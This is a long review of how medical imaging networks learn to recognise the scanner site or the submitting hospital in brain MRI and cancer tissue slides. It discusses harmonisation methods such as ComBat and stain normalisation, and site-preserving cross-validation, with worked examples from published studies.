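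The easiest studies to recognise had used a single site, with strict rules about whom to scan and how. The forest often confused CORR, a collection from 32 sites that covered a wide range of ages, with other studies. Maguolo and Nanni's network had the same difficulty with the COVID-19 repository, which also came from many places.

Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, used 1,880 scans from 41 sites that they had assembled to train models that detect Parkinson's disease. Of these scans, 46% came from people with the disease. They trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to identify each scan's site and compared three versions of the scans.

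The network was right 85% of the time on scans with the skull removed, the shading corrected and the brain aligned. Adding histogram matching, which adjusts the brightness values of each scan until their overall mix resembles that of a reference brain, left the accuracy at 85%. Histogram matching changes every voxel of a given brightness in the same way, so it cannot correct shading or distortion that affects only part of the image.

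The last version contained no brightness, only a deformation map, which records how much software had to expand or compress the brain at each voxel to fit it to the template exactly. The network still named the correct site 54% of the time. As a check, Souza and colleagues divided the scans at random into ten invented sites of 188 scans each. Networks trained on those did no better than chance, about 10%, so the real sites must differ in some way.

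Factors other than equipment could also explain the 54%. The network recognised the site from the deformation maps for 74% of healthy people but only 32% of patients, and age contributed significantly to its accuracy. Heatmaps highlighted the fluid-filled ventricles and the grooves of the cortex, which widen with age. Alignment software also tends to make errors in these areas, so the team could not separate the effects of ageing from those of misalignment.

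Souza and colleagues warn that a disease classifier trained on such data could be a "secret site classifier", but say they did not test this. Glocker and colleagues had earlier shown that a random forest uses the site when the site predicts the label, though they showed this only for sex, using combinations of site and sex that they had arranged themselves.

### A clue added by preprocessing

Careful preparation can also add clues that were not in the original scan. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) examined the step that removes the skull from the image. They trained the same small network on several versions of 990 scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of healthy people of similar age and sex.

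The network classified 71% of scans correctly with the skull in place and 82% with it removed. Tinauer and colleagues then converted the skull-stripped scans to pure black and white, which removed the texture of the brain tissue and left mainly its shape. Accuracy was still between 78% and 82%. The heatmaps of the networks trained on skull-stripped scans concentrated on the outline of the brain, which the stripping software had drawn.

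Tinauer and colleagues call this shortcut learning, because the network relied on an edge that the preparation had created. The evidence for that label is mixed, since the brain's outline also carries real information about Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the brain. A network may also do better simply because it no longer has to learn to ignore the skull. Removing the skull from the test scans with a different program would help to separate these explanations, since a network that relied on the edge left by one program should then do worse. A test at another hospital might not reveal the problem, because that hospital could use the same software.

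### Equipment or the people scanned

Even when volunteers are matched on age and sex, a source classifier may be recognising some unrecorded difference between them rather than the scanner. Researchers can settle this by scanning the same people at every site. The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) recommends using these travelling volunteers as a direct and reliable test, because any systematic difference between the sites must then come from the scanning.

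Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, sent nine healthy men to 12 Japanese sites for a total of 411 scanning sessions. They used functional MRI, which takes a rapid series of images to record the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. From each series they calculated 35,778 connection strengths, one for every pair among 268 brain regions, measuring how closely the activity of the two regions rose and fell together.

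They combined these sessions with scans of 805 patients and healthy people from nine of the sites. For each connection they fitted a model of the form

connection strength = average + equipment + recruitment + disorder + individual + noise

The equipment term is the same for the travellers and the patients at a given site, while the recruitment term applies only to the people each site enrolled. Suppose a connection is on average 0.08 stronger among Eastgate's healthy volunteers than among Westbrook's. If the travellers' readings are 0.05 higher at Eastgate, equipment accounts for 0.05 of the gap and recruitment for 0.03.

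Yamashita and colleagues summarised each term by its standard deviation over all the connections, which measures how far it typically shifts one.

| Source of difference | Typical shift in connection strength |
|---|---|
| Individual person | 0.066 |
| Equipment and settings | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Major depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Recruitment of healthy people | 0.027 |
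| Recruitment of patients with schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Recruitment of patients with depression | 0.021 |

Changing the scanner typically shifted a connection by more than any of the three disorders did. Recruitment had a smaller effect than equipment, close to that of a disorder. The pattern of equipment differences also correlated weakly with the patterns of the disorders (up to 0.31), so a classifier for depression could mistake part of one site's equipment effect for the illness.

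The largest part of the equipment effect came from the direction in which the scanner encodes position in each image, followed by the manufacturer, then the receiving coil and the scanner model. Staff choose the encoding direction, so hospitals with identical machines could still produce different signatures.

These figures are rough. Only 48 patients had schizophrenia, and estimates from small groups are noisier, which inflates their typical shift. All the patients with autism came from a single site, so that row also includes some recruitment effect. The travellers were all men between 24 and 32. The results also do not apply directly to the still images that the earlier studies used. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that functional scans vary much more between scanners than structural ones do, partly because they use very fast pulse sequences that are sensitive to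 imperfections in the magnetic field.

Yamashita and colleagues also tested whether the recruitment differences were due to chance in small samples, in which case they should shrink steadily as a site enrols more people. A model in which each site recruits from its own distinct population fitted better, although the comparison used only six sites. If that model is correct, 100 people from each of ten hospitals represent a country better than 1,000 people from one hospital, however carefully that hospital matches its patients.

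### Site recognised without any training

The probes in the hip and chest studies recovered the scanner or the hospital from networks that had not been trained to recognise it, but they could not show why the networks contained that information.

In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) designed two controls to distinguish three reasons why a probe on a frozen network can identify the site of a brain scan. Pretraining may have taught the network to represent the site, the architecture may preserve the information even without training, or the site may already be easy to identify from the scan without a network.

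Rahbar used brain scans of people with and without autism from two collections, ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II. The first set covered 546 people from six ABIDE-I sites, and Rahbar repeated the work with data from six different sites in ABIDE-II. Rahbar resampled each scan to 1.7 mm voxels, scaled its brightness to run from 0 to 1, and cropped or padded it to a cube of 96 voxels per side, but did not remove the skull, correct the shading or align the brain to a template.

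Rahbar compared three copies of SwinUNETR, a network that combines a transformer with a convolutional network. One had learned from about 41,000 unlabelled UK Biobank brain scans, another had learned from CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random filters. Rahbar averaged the output of each of the network's five stages over the whole brain, which gave between 48 and 768 features per person, and trained a probe on them.

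The targets had different numbers of categories, so plain accuracies would not be comparable. Rahbar therefore used the score

d = (bAcc − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where bAcc is the balanced accuracy and K is the number of categories. Negative values count as 0. With six sites, K is 6 and guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 1/6, or 16.7%, for a score of 0. A balanced accuracy of 96.3% gives (0.963 − 0.167) / 0.833, or about 0.956. For sex, K is 2, so a score of 0.33 means a balanced accuracy of only about 67%. Age is a number rather than a category, and for that Rahbar reported R², the share of the variation in age that the probe explained.

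| Input to the probe | Site score, ABIDE-I | Site score, ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|
| Network pretrained on brain scans, last stage | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| Network pretrained on CT scans, last stage | 0.926 | 0.79 |
| Untrained network, last stage | 0.956 | 0.88 |
| Scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, no network | 0.95 | not reported |

The first control, an untrained network, did as well as the pretrained ones on both collections, so the networks did not need pretraining to identify the site. The result also held for untrained versions of two other architectures. Averaged over three random starts each, a vision transformer scored 0.916 and ResNet, a convolutional network, scored 0.987.

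An untrained network can do this because its random filters still respond to brightness, contrast and texture, so each feature is an arbitrary summary of the scan. If Eastgate's scans are smoother than Westbrook's, many of these features will differ between the two hospitals. The probe is the only part that is trained, and it only has to learn which features differ.

For the second control, Rahbar removed the network and trained a probe on the shrunken scan, which has only 1,728 values. The probe identified the site with a score of 0.95, so the architecture was not needed either. The same values predicted sex with a score of 0.33 and explained only 7% of the variation in age.

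Each of those 1,728 values covers a cube about 14 mm wide, so fine noise can hardly have played a part. The probe must have used coarse properties such as shading, contrast or the head's position in the frame, though the control does not show which of them revealed the site. Rahbar's minimal preparation left all of these in place. Aligned and corrected scans might therefore give a lower score with this control, but Glocker and colleagues could still recognise the study after both steps.

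The controls indicate that site information comes with the scan, and every network that Rahbar tested preserved it. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that pretraining added the site to the features, and developers have to remove it deliberately instead of relying on cleaner training data. The same caution applies to the mammography probe on Mammo-CLIP, since an untrained network might have identified the collections just as well. Rahbar recommends reporting both controls with every probe of a brain foundation model.

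Rahbar tested only two pretrained networks, both with the same architecture, so the controls do not rule out that pretraining can add information about the site. The controls also do not test whether a disease classifier relies on the site.

### What else the brain probes could read

On ABIDE-I, the site was easier to predict than the person's sex, diagnosis or age. Site scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.96 across the network's stages, while no score for the other three exceeded 0.41 at any stage. Age was easiest to predict from the middle stage, with an R² of about 0.4. The last stage, which developers often reuse, had the highest site score and retained almost no information about age.

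Rahbar also tested whether pretraining helped with sex, age or diagnosis. In averages over 50 random divisions of the people into training and test sets, a pretrained network beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 in one of 30 comparisons, and the untrained network was ahead by at least that much in nine. With a single division, pretraining appeared to help in five comparisons. The largest of those gaps was 0.157, for diagnosis, and it shrank to 0.023 in the average.

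Rahbar acknowledges that this null result is weak. All the networks predicted the personal attributes poorly, so the comparison might have missed a real benefit of pretraining. The finding about site does not depend on this comparison.

Some of Rahbar's other checks, including those with the shrunken scan and other network architectures, used only one division. The choice of division can change a site score by 0.03 to 0.05, far too little to undermine the main result but enough to make the ranking of the networks uncertain.

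The site score kept at least 95% of its value when Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features, so differences in these between the people each centre recruited probably explain little of it. Head movement during the scan could still differ between centres, for example if one scanned more restless children. ABIDE has no travelling volunteers, so Rahbar could not separate the effects of the equipment from those of the people the way Yamashita and colleagues did.

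The same pattern appeared in functional scans of the same people. The raw connection strengths predicted site with a score of 0.81 and age with an R² of 0.51, a much smaller gap than in structural scans. The site score fell to 0.65 after one layer of random filters and to 0.36 after five. Age was almost impossible to predict after the first layer. Rahbar did not test a pretrained network on these scans.

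Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, tested BrainLM and SwiFT, two pretrained networks for functional MRI. They used ADHD-200, a collection of data from children and adolescents with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) at nine sites. A probe on BrainLM's features identified the site with 94.3% accuracy. The best probes for diagnosis reached 71.1% on SwiFT and 67.5% on BrainLM. About 64% of the people in the collection had no ADHD, so always answering "no ADHD" would have been nearly as accurate.

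Three of the nine groups came from Peking University, which scanned them on identical machines with identical settings. Of these three, the third group formed the most distinct cluster in BrainLM's features. It was all boys, who were about two years older on average than the children in the first group, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the clusters. A probe can thus recognise a batch of scans even when the recorded equipment is the same.

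Tao and colleagues also repeated Glocker and colleagues' test, with ADHD diagnosis in place of sex. They combined healthy children from Peking with patients from KKI, an American site that used a different make of scanner. The probe on SwiFT's features diagnosed every test case correctly, and did so again when they reversed the roles of the two sites. With both patients and healthy children from both sites, accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 76.9% at Peking alone and 72.0% at KKI alone. Judging by the percentages, the test sets had about 25 children per site, so the fall after pooling could partly be chance. The perfect scores probably came from recognising the site, because nothing else in the study suggests that the features could reveal ADHD so clearly.

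### Removing the site from measurements

Harmonisation is processing meant to remove differences between sites or scanners from images or measurements. The simplest method subtracts each site's average from its measurements and divides by the site's spread. Suppose Eastgate scans people in their seventies and Westbrook scans people in their twenties. The ventricles grow with age, so Eastgate's average ventricle volume is much larger. The correction makes the two averages equal, which removes the difference due to age along with any difference due to the scanner.

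ComBat, a method that genetics researchers developed for laboratory batches, tries to avoid this loss. It fits a model of each measurement and then calculates

harmonised value = (Y − α − βk − γ) / δ + α + βk

where Y is the original measurement, α is the overall average, and βk is the expected effect of variables to keep, such as age and sex. The site shifts the measurement by γ and multiplies its spread by δ. Suppose a woman's hippocampus, a structure important for memory, measures 3.1 cubic centimetres at Eastgate, and the model expects 3.5 for her age and sex. If Eastgate's scanner lowers readings by 0.2 and widens their spread by a factor of 1.25, her harmonised value is (3.1 − 3.5 + 0.2) / 1.25 + 3.5, or 3.34.

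Wachinger and colleagues compared these methods by repeating Name That Dataset on volumes alone. The simple correction reduced accuracy from 69% to 43%, but it nearly erased the link between age and ventricle size. ComBat preserved that link when age and sex were among the variables it was set to keep, and accuracy was 50%. Additionally removing the main pattern of variation across all the measurements lowered accuracy to 45%. Harmonisation also improved age estimates for people in studies left out of the training.

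Even perfect harmonisation should not reduce the accuracy of identifying a study to chance, because studies that enrol people of different ages would remain recognisable from age alone. Wachinger and colleagues take the 37.9% accuracy achieved from age and sex as the floor. *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection*, a study of bipolar disorder with data from eight sites, reports that harmonisation cut a source classifier's F1 score from 95% to 23%. This fall shows that the method removed differences between sites, but not whether some of them were real differences between patients.

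The result also depends on the source classifier used to check it. After Tao and colleagues applied ComBat to BrainLM's features, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from 94.3% to 28.5%, but a support vector machine that could draw curved boundaries still reached 64.0%. ComBat equalises the average and spread of each feature separately but does not correct differences in how features vary together. Suppose two features rise together at one hospital but move in opposite directions at another. If their averages and spreads are the same at both hospitals, a curved boundary can separate the two groups of scans but a straight line cannot.

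Checking one location at a time can also miss traces of the scanner. *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu, 2026) analyses maps of cortical thickness from 58 sites. Before harmonisation, average thickness differed significantly between scanners at 92% of voxels, and afterwards at fewer than 0.5%. This is a large improvement for a researcher who compares one brain region between patients and healthy people, but a network that combines thousands of voxels could still identify the site.

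Other methods use neural networks to redraw the scans themselves. Caldera, Cavinato and Ieva (2026), in *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement*, trained one to separate the anatomy in a scan from the scanner's style and redraw it in a neutral style. This reduced the average error in predicting a person's age from 4.08 to 2.81 years and raised the AUC for Alzheimer's disease from 0.857 to 0.899.

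Redrawn scans can look alike and still give different measurements. *Evaluation of neuroCombat and Deep Learning Harmonization for Multi-Site Magnetic Resonance Neuroimaging* describes scans of young people, some of whom had been exposed to alcohol before birth. After a network evened out the contrast, scans from different sites looked more similar, but the same seven brain regions still differed significantly in volume between sites. ComBat removed all seven differences.

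Scanning the same volunteers at several sites gives a stricter check, because it shows how much of the equipment effect remains in the same brain after correction. Yamashita and colleagues used half of their travelling volunteers' data to estimate the equipment effect, subtracted it, and measured what was left in the other half. The effect fell by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat. ComBat did not use the travellers' data, so it could not separate equipment differences from differences in who each site recruited. In a test on people from outside the study, ComBat gave the best classifier for depression but made the one for schizophrenia worse than no harmonisation. The travellers' method improved every prediction.

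*Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026) describes ON-Harmony, a project that scanned each of 20 people on up to eight 3-tesla machines from three manufacturers. Harmonisation made measurements of the same person from different machines more alike, but they still varied more than repeat scans on a single machine.

### What removal can cost

Developers who reuse a frozen foundation model cannot retrain it to ignore the site, but they can change its features. Rahbar tested a method that trains a linear classifier to recognise the site, sets each combination of features the classifier relies on to the same value for every scan, and then repeats the process with a new classifier. The method lowered the site score at the last stage of the brain-pretrained network from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat lowered it to 0.

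Removing site information did not harm the prediction of a single label. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex at sites left out of training was 58.0% without removal, 62.6% with the repeated classifiers and 61.6% with ComBat, but neither gain was statistically significant. For autism, which was tied more closely to the site, ComBat did better because it could preserve information about the diagnosis while adjusting for the site.

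Rahbar then tried segmentation, which labels every voxel with the brain structure it belongs to. A second network, the decoder, produces these labels from the features of all five stages. Rahbar measured their overlap with reference labels by the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The decoder scored 0.84 at sites it had not been trained on, so the differences between scanners did not prevent it from working at new sites.

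Removing site information from the last stage alone changed nothing, but removing it from all five stages lowered the Dice score to 0.18. The decoder had previously outlined the hippocampus well but now missed it almost completely, with a score of 0.004. As a control, Rahbar removed the same number of randomly chosen combinations of features, and the Dice score was still 0.83.

Rahbar concludes that the features that encode the site also encode anatomy. The random control rules out damage from merely having fewer features, but not damage from a mismatch between the altered features and the decoder. Combinations of features that separate sites well probably vary a great deal from scan to scan, and the decoder was trained with that variation present. Removing it after training would make the decoder's output worse even if the anatomy were still available elsewhere in the features. Training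 a new decoder on the altered features would show how much of the anatomy was lost.

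## Submitting hospital recognised from cancer tissue slides

A tumour normally passes through a single laboratory, which fixes and stains it in its own way, whereas researchers can scan one volunteer's brain at a dozen hospitals. Much of the evidence on tissue slides comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American public collection of more than 20,000 slide images with clinical and genetic records. Well over a hundred hospitals and tissue suppliers contributed to it. Researchers use it to train networks to predict what a pathologist cannot normally see in a stained slide, such as whether a tumour carries a particular mutation.

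Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, investigated how much deep learning predictions from tissue slides depend on recognising the hospital. They studied more than 3,000 patients with one of six cancers: breast, colorectal, kidney, head and neck, lung adenocarcinoma or lung squamous cell carcinoma. In breast cancer, patients at different hospitals differed significantly in age, ancestry, tumour type and how often the disease progressed within three years. The submitting hospital could therefore confound predictions of many outcomes.

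### From a slide to a prediction

A scanned slide can have billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once. Howard and colleagues had a pathologist outline the tumour on each slide, partly to keep ink marks out of the analysis. Their program then cut the outlined area into tiles of 299 by 299 pixels, each covering tissue about 0.3 mm across.

Every tile took the label of its whole slide, so all tiles from a tumour with a mutation in the gene TP53, for example, counted as positive. The team trained Xception, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs, to predict the label from single tiles. Researchers usually average the tile probabilities to get a prediction for the slide.

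This labelling method may lead a network to learn the hospital's signature more readily than the biology. Many tiles from a mutated tumour may show no effect of the mutation, but nearly all will show the laboratory's stain and the scanner's settings.

To predict the hospital, Howard and colleagues divided each cancer's slides into three parts, with every hospital represented in all three. They trained on two parts and tested on the third, repeating this until each part had been the test set. For each hospital, they calculated the AUC for distinguishing its slides from those of the other hospitals, then averaged the AUCs.

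The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for lung squamous cell carcinoma to 0.998 for kidney cancer. At these values, a slide from a given hospital nearly always received a higher score for that hospital than a slide from elsewhere did. AUC doesn't measure the share of slides for which the network named the right hospital.

A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics reached an average AUC of 0.623, ranging from 0.511 for lung squamous cell carcinoma to 0.781 for colorectal cancer. The recorded differences between patients therefore explain little of the result. Unrecorded differences could explain more, because slides show details of the tumour that the clinical characteristics don't include.

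### Evening out the stain

Slides from different laboratories differ most obviously in colour. When Howard and colleagues mapped the network's features for breast cancer, the slides ranged from mostly purple to mostly pink. To make images from different laboratories comparable, pathology researchers often use stain normalisation, which adjusts a slide's colours to match a reference slide.

One common version, Macenko's method, relies on the way dyes absorb light. It first converts the brightness I of each pixel, in each colour channel, to an optical density,

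OD = −log(I / I₀)

where I₀ is the brightness of bare glass. The contributions of the two dyes simply add up on this scale, so

OD = h × H + e × E

where H and E are the colours of pure haematoxylin and eosin on that slide, and h and e are the amounts of each dye at the pixel. The program estimates H and E from the slide, works out h and e for every pixel, rescales them to the reference slide's range and recalculates the image with the reference colours. If Eastgate's slides are more purple than Westbrook's because its haematoxylin is stronger, this step should remove most of the difference. Reinhard's method is simpler, and only matches the average and spread of each colour channel to those of the reference.

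Howard and colleagues tried both methods, two kinds of greyscale conversion and random changes of colour during training. Normalisation lowered the scores modestly, but the average AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every normalisation method. Greyscale conversion lowered the AUC most. Christiana Healthcare, the easiest breast cancer contributor to recognise, was still the easiest after Macenko's method.

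Texture may explain why the hospital remained recognisable after colour normalisation. The team measured how often pixels of grey level i lie next to pixels of grey level j. The sum ΣPᵢⱼ², where Pᵢⱼ is the share of neighbouring pairs with those levels, measures how uniform the texture is. It equals 1 if every pair is the same and 0.01 if the pairs are spread evenly over 100 combinations. In breast, colorectal and kidney cancer, this measure differed more between hospitals than any other they calculated, whichever normalisation they used. Correcting colours pixel by pixel does little to remove differences in sharpness, scanner noise or compression.

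Some of these traces are hard to see on an ordinary slide. Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images*, removed the colour from a TCGA slide and stretched its contrast, which revealed air bubbles and stripes from the scanner. Dawood, Keller and Minhas (2023), in *Do Tissue Source Sites Leave Identifiable Signatures in Whole Slide Images*, also trained models to predict the hospital and found that stain normalisation did not significantly reduce the hospital's signature.

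### Technique or biology

Hospitals treat different people, so a network might recognise a hospital from its patients' tumours rather than its laboratory work. Howard and colleagues tried to compare these two explanations in a simulation. They used breast cancer slides from only one contributor, the University of Pittsburgh, to keep real differences in technique small.

The network had to pick out 23 target slides from 69. The other 46 were unaltered slides of tumours with oestrogen receptors, proteins that respond to the hormone oestrogen. The absence of these receptors served as the biological difference because networks can detect it fairly well from a slide. The researchers varied the share of receptor-negative tumours among the targets from 0% to 100%. Separately, they applied an artificial staining artefact, an increase of up to 5% in hue, saturation and brightness, to between 0% and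 100% of the targets.

Without the artefact, the network found the targets more easily when more of them were receptor-negative. This relationship broke down as the researchers added the artefact to more of the slides. When all the targets had the artefact, the AUC was 1.00, and the most effective correction, greyscale conversion, lowered it only to 0.934. Howard and colleagues note that the scores for real hospitals were similarly high and fell by similar amounts, and conclude that technique is the main reason networks recognise hospitals.

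The simulation shows that a colour shift of a few per cent is enough to produce scores this high, and that it can outweigh a biological difference that networks detect well. It gives weaker evidence about the real hospitals, because other causes could also produce a score near 1 that falls slightly in greyscale. The simulated artefact was also a cleaner signal than real staining, which varies from week to week within one laboratory. The researchers tested only one biological difference, whereas real groups of patients differ in many ways.

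The low AUC from clinical characteristics and the differences in colour and texture support their conclusion. Technique is probably the main cause, but these experiments cannot measure how much it contributes. Having several laboratories stain and scan neighbouring slices from the same tumours would test this more directly, much as the Japanese team sent its volunteers to several scanners.

### Keeping each hospital in one fold

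Researchers usually evaluate a model on TCGA by dividing the patients into folds with the same proportion of each outcome, ignoring which hospital each slide came from. Most hospitals therefore appear in both the training and the test data, so a model can score higher by recognising the hospital, as in any internal test.

Howard and colleagues propose preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all of a hospital's slides into the same fold, so the network is always tested on hospitals it has not seen. The method also requires the outcome to be balanced across the folds. If a random division put all the hospitals with many mutated tumours into one fold, the training and test sets would have very different shares of these tumours, which would distort the estimate of the network's performance.

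The method treats the choice of folds as an optimisation problem. Let mₛ꜀ be 1 if hospital s is in fold c and 0 if it is not. Let nₛf be the number of patients from hospital s in category f, such as "mutated" or "not mutated", and let k be the number of folds. The program looks for the assignment with the smallest

Error = Σ over f and c of (Σₛ mₛ꜀ nₛf − Σₛ nₛf / k)²

subject to Σ꜀ mₛ꜀ = 1 for every hospital, so that each hospital belongs to exactly one fold. Inside the brackets is the gap between the number of patients of category f that fold c contains and the number it would contain if the division were perfectly even. Because the gaps are squared, this is a quadratic programming problem.

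Suppose Eastgate, Westbrook and two more invented hospitals, Northfield and Southport, each contribute 100 patients. The mutation appears in 30 patients at Eastgate, 3 at Westbrook, 10 at Northfield and 25 at Southport, so 68 tumours are mutated and 332 are not. With two folds, each should contain 34 mutated tumours and 166 others.

| Hospitals in one fold | Hospitals in the other | Mutated tumours in each fold | Error |
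|---|---|---|---|
| Eastgate and Westbrook | Northfield and Southport | 33 and 35 | 4 |
| Eastgate and Northfield | Westbrook and Southport | 40 and 28 | 144 |
| Eastgate and Southport | Westbrook and Northfield | 55 and 13 | 1,764 |

The program would pair Eastgate with Westbrook. Putting one hospital in a fold by itself and the other three together gives an error above 11,000, because the folds would differ so much in size. Four hospitals are easy to check by hand, but 30 hospitals and three folds allow about 200 trillion assignments, so Howard and colleagues used commercial optimisation software.

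For 32 of the 58 outcomes studied, the folds were as well balanced as folds made without regard to hospital. For seven outcomes, at least one group in a fold was more than ten patients away from an even division. All seven were in colorectal cancer, which had fewer contributing hospitals. For one, a single fold held more than three quarters of the patients, because one organisation had supplied most of the samples with a known result.

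The method also depends on what counts as one hospital. TCGA gives each contributing hospital a separate code for each type of cancer. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that 510 such codes in its TCGA data correspond to 166 recorded names, and cautions that different names do not guarantee different institutions or scanners. Folds that appear separate could therefore contain slides from the same laboratory.

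### Which predictions held up

Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict all 58 outcomes, using both the usual folds and folds that kept the hospitals apart. Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and the change ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. With the usual folds, the networks predicted 56 of the outcomes better than chance. With the hospitals kept apart, the AUC fell for 51 of these 56, and 20 were no longer predictable better than chance.

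If the hospital made no difference, we would expect about half of the 56 to decline by chance, so 51 is strong evidence of a general effect. The figure of 20 is weaker evidence, because some of those outcomes were barely predictable to begin with. Cancer stage in lung squamous cell carcinoma, for example, fell from 0.537 to 0.466. The table gives some of the declines the paper reports.

| Outcome | Cancer | AUC with the usual folds | AUC with hospitals kept apart |
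|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Lung squamous | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung squamous | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| No progression within three years | Lung squamous | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| No progression within three years | Head and neck | 0.614 | 0.548 |
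| Mucus-producing tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Performance dropped much less for outcomes with a visible basis in the tissue. Predictions of tumour grade in kidney and head and neck cancer, and of hormone receptors and the two main tumour types in breast cancer, hardly changed. Several mutations remained detectable, including TP53 in breast cancer and BRAF in colorectal cancer. Microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that doctors use when choosing immunotherapy, also remained detectable. Pathologists already know that this fault changes how a tumour looks.

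The method therefore separates predictions that probably rest on the tumour from those that probably rest on the hospital, but it can misclassify individual outcomes. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the AUCs for rare mutations could change by chance. Chance might also explain values well below 0.5, such as 0.404 for the ALK fusion, though the network could instead have learned a link between stain and mutation that was reversed at the new hospitals. A real association that exists at only one hospital may also disappear, because no hospital's slides appear in both training and testing.

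A prediction that passes this test has still been tested only on TCGA slides. Howard and colleagues regard testing on slides from outside the collection as the gold standard, and suggest using their method to decide which predictions are worth that expense.

Stain normalisation was more useful here than for hiding the hospital. Without it, 36% of the predictable outcomes became undetectable when the hospitals were kept apart, compared with 17.5% after Macenko's method and 26.8% after Reinhard's. Howard and colleagues suggest that normalisation makes the differences between laboratories subtler, so a network is more likely to learn from the tumour. A network can therefore rely less on the hospital even though a source classifier still recognises it easily.

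### Ancestry predicted from the hospital's stain

The largest drop in AUC, 0.291, was for predicting genetic ancestry in breast cancer. With the usual folds, a network seemed to predict a patient's ancestry from her tumour with an AUC of 0.798, but when no hospital contributed to both the training and test sets, it did no better than chance.

Howard and colleagues tested this explanation at the University of Chicago, the only breast cancer contributor where most patients had African ancestry. If the network had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry, it should predict African ancestry too often for Chicago's other patients. Networks trained with the usual folds made this error significantly more often than networks trained without Chicago's slides.

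This check covers 2,206 tiles from only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry, and its significance test treated tiles from the same patient as independent. The fall from 0.798 to 0.507, measured on 905 patients, is much better evidence.

Ancestry could still affect how breast tumours look, despite both results. Howard and colleagues note that African American patients more often have high-grade tumours and tumours without the usual receptors, which a network could detect. Keeping Chicago in the test fold also removes many of the patients with African ancestry from the training data. In colorectal cancer, the AUC stayed at 0.795 when no hospital was in both the training and test data. This could reflect biology, shared laboratories or the poorer balance of the folds in that cancer.

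*The Impact of Digital Histopathology Batch Effect on Deep Learning Model Accuracy* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes how such a shortcut could harm patients. Suppose a hospital treats mostly women of African ancestry, and their cancers return more often for reasons unrelated to the tumour, such as delayed treatment. A network trained to predict recurrence could learn to associate that hospital's stain with recurrence. It would then rate low-risk women there as high-risk, and their doctors might give them unnecessary chemotherapy.

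Kun-Hsing Yu, whose team found demographic bias in four pathology models in 2025, told Harvard Medical School that reading a patient's demographics from a slide is thought of as a "mission impossible" for a human pathologist.

### A network trained only on cancer type

Howard and colleagues trained a network to recognise the hospital directly. Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, tested whether a network trained for another task also learns to recognise the hospital. They used 8,579 TCGA slides of a wide range of cancers, from 141 sites, and took about 55 patches from each slide.

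The researchers compared two DenseNet-121 networks, one trained only on everyday photographs and the other, KimiaNet, trained to classify 30 types of cancer from TCGA slides. Neither was given hospital names during training. The researchers extracted 1,024 features per patch from each network and trained a small classifier on them to predict the submitting hospital.

The 24 largest contributing sites supplied more than 74% of the slides and were analysed separately from the rest. For these 24, the classifier was right 70% of the time with features from the network trained on photographs and 86% with KimiaNet's. For the smaller sites, the figures were 53% and 75%.

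The 70% result shows that general image features are enough to recognise many hospitals, as Rahbar found for brain scans with untrained networks. Slides from the company Indivumed, which all have a similar purplish tint, were recognised almost perfectly from either network's features. The 86% result is more worrying because the two networks differ only in the training on cancer type. That training made the hospital easier to identify from the features, although a network that relied purely on the tumour would not need information about the hospital.

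The hospital was a useful clue to the type of cancer. The researchers counted 57 of the 141 sites as having supplied only one type, though inconsistent names may have inflated this number slightly. Recognising one of these sites is enough to identify the cancer type. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large New York cancer centre, supplied 18 types, so recognising it would only rule some out.

KimiaNet's features might instead reveal the hospital indirectly, because they reflect the type of cancer, which narrows down the hospital. Dehkharghanian and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment within each type of cancer, so that the type gave no information about the hospital. KimiaNet's features were still better for identifying the hospital in every type, by 14 percentage points on average.

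This control rules out the indirect route, but the researchers go further and conclude that KimiaNet exploited the hospital to classify cancers. Another possible explanation is that any network trained on tissue slides learns features that describe colour and texture more finely than those learned from photographs. Such features would improve the recognition of hospitals even if the network did not use the hospital to classify cancers. Training the same network on slides from a single laboratory, then measuring how well the TCGA hospitals can be identified from its features, would help to decide between the two explanations. Testing the cancer predictions with preserved-site folds would also help.

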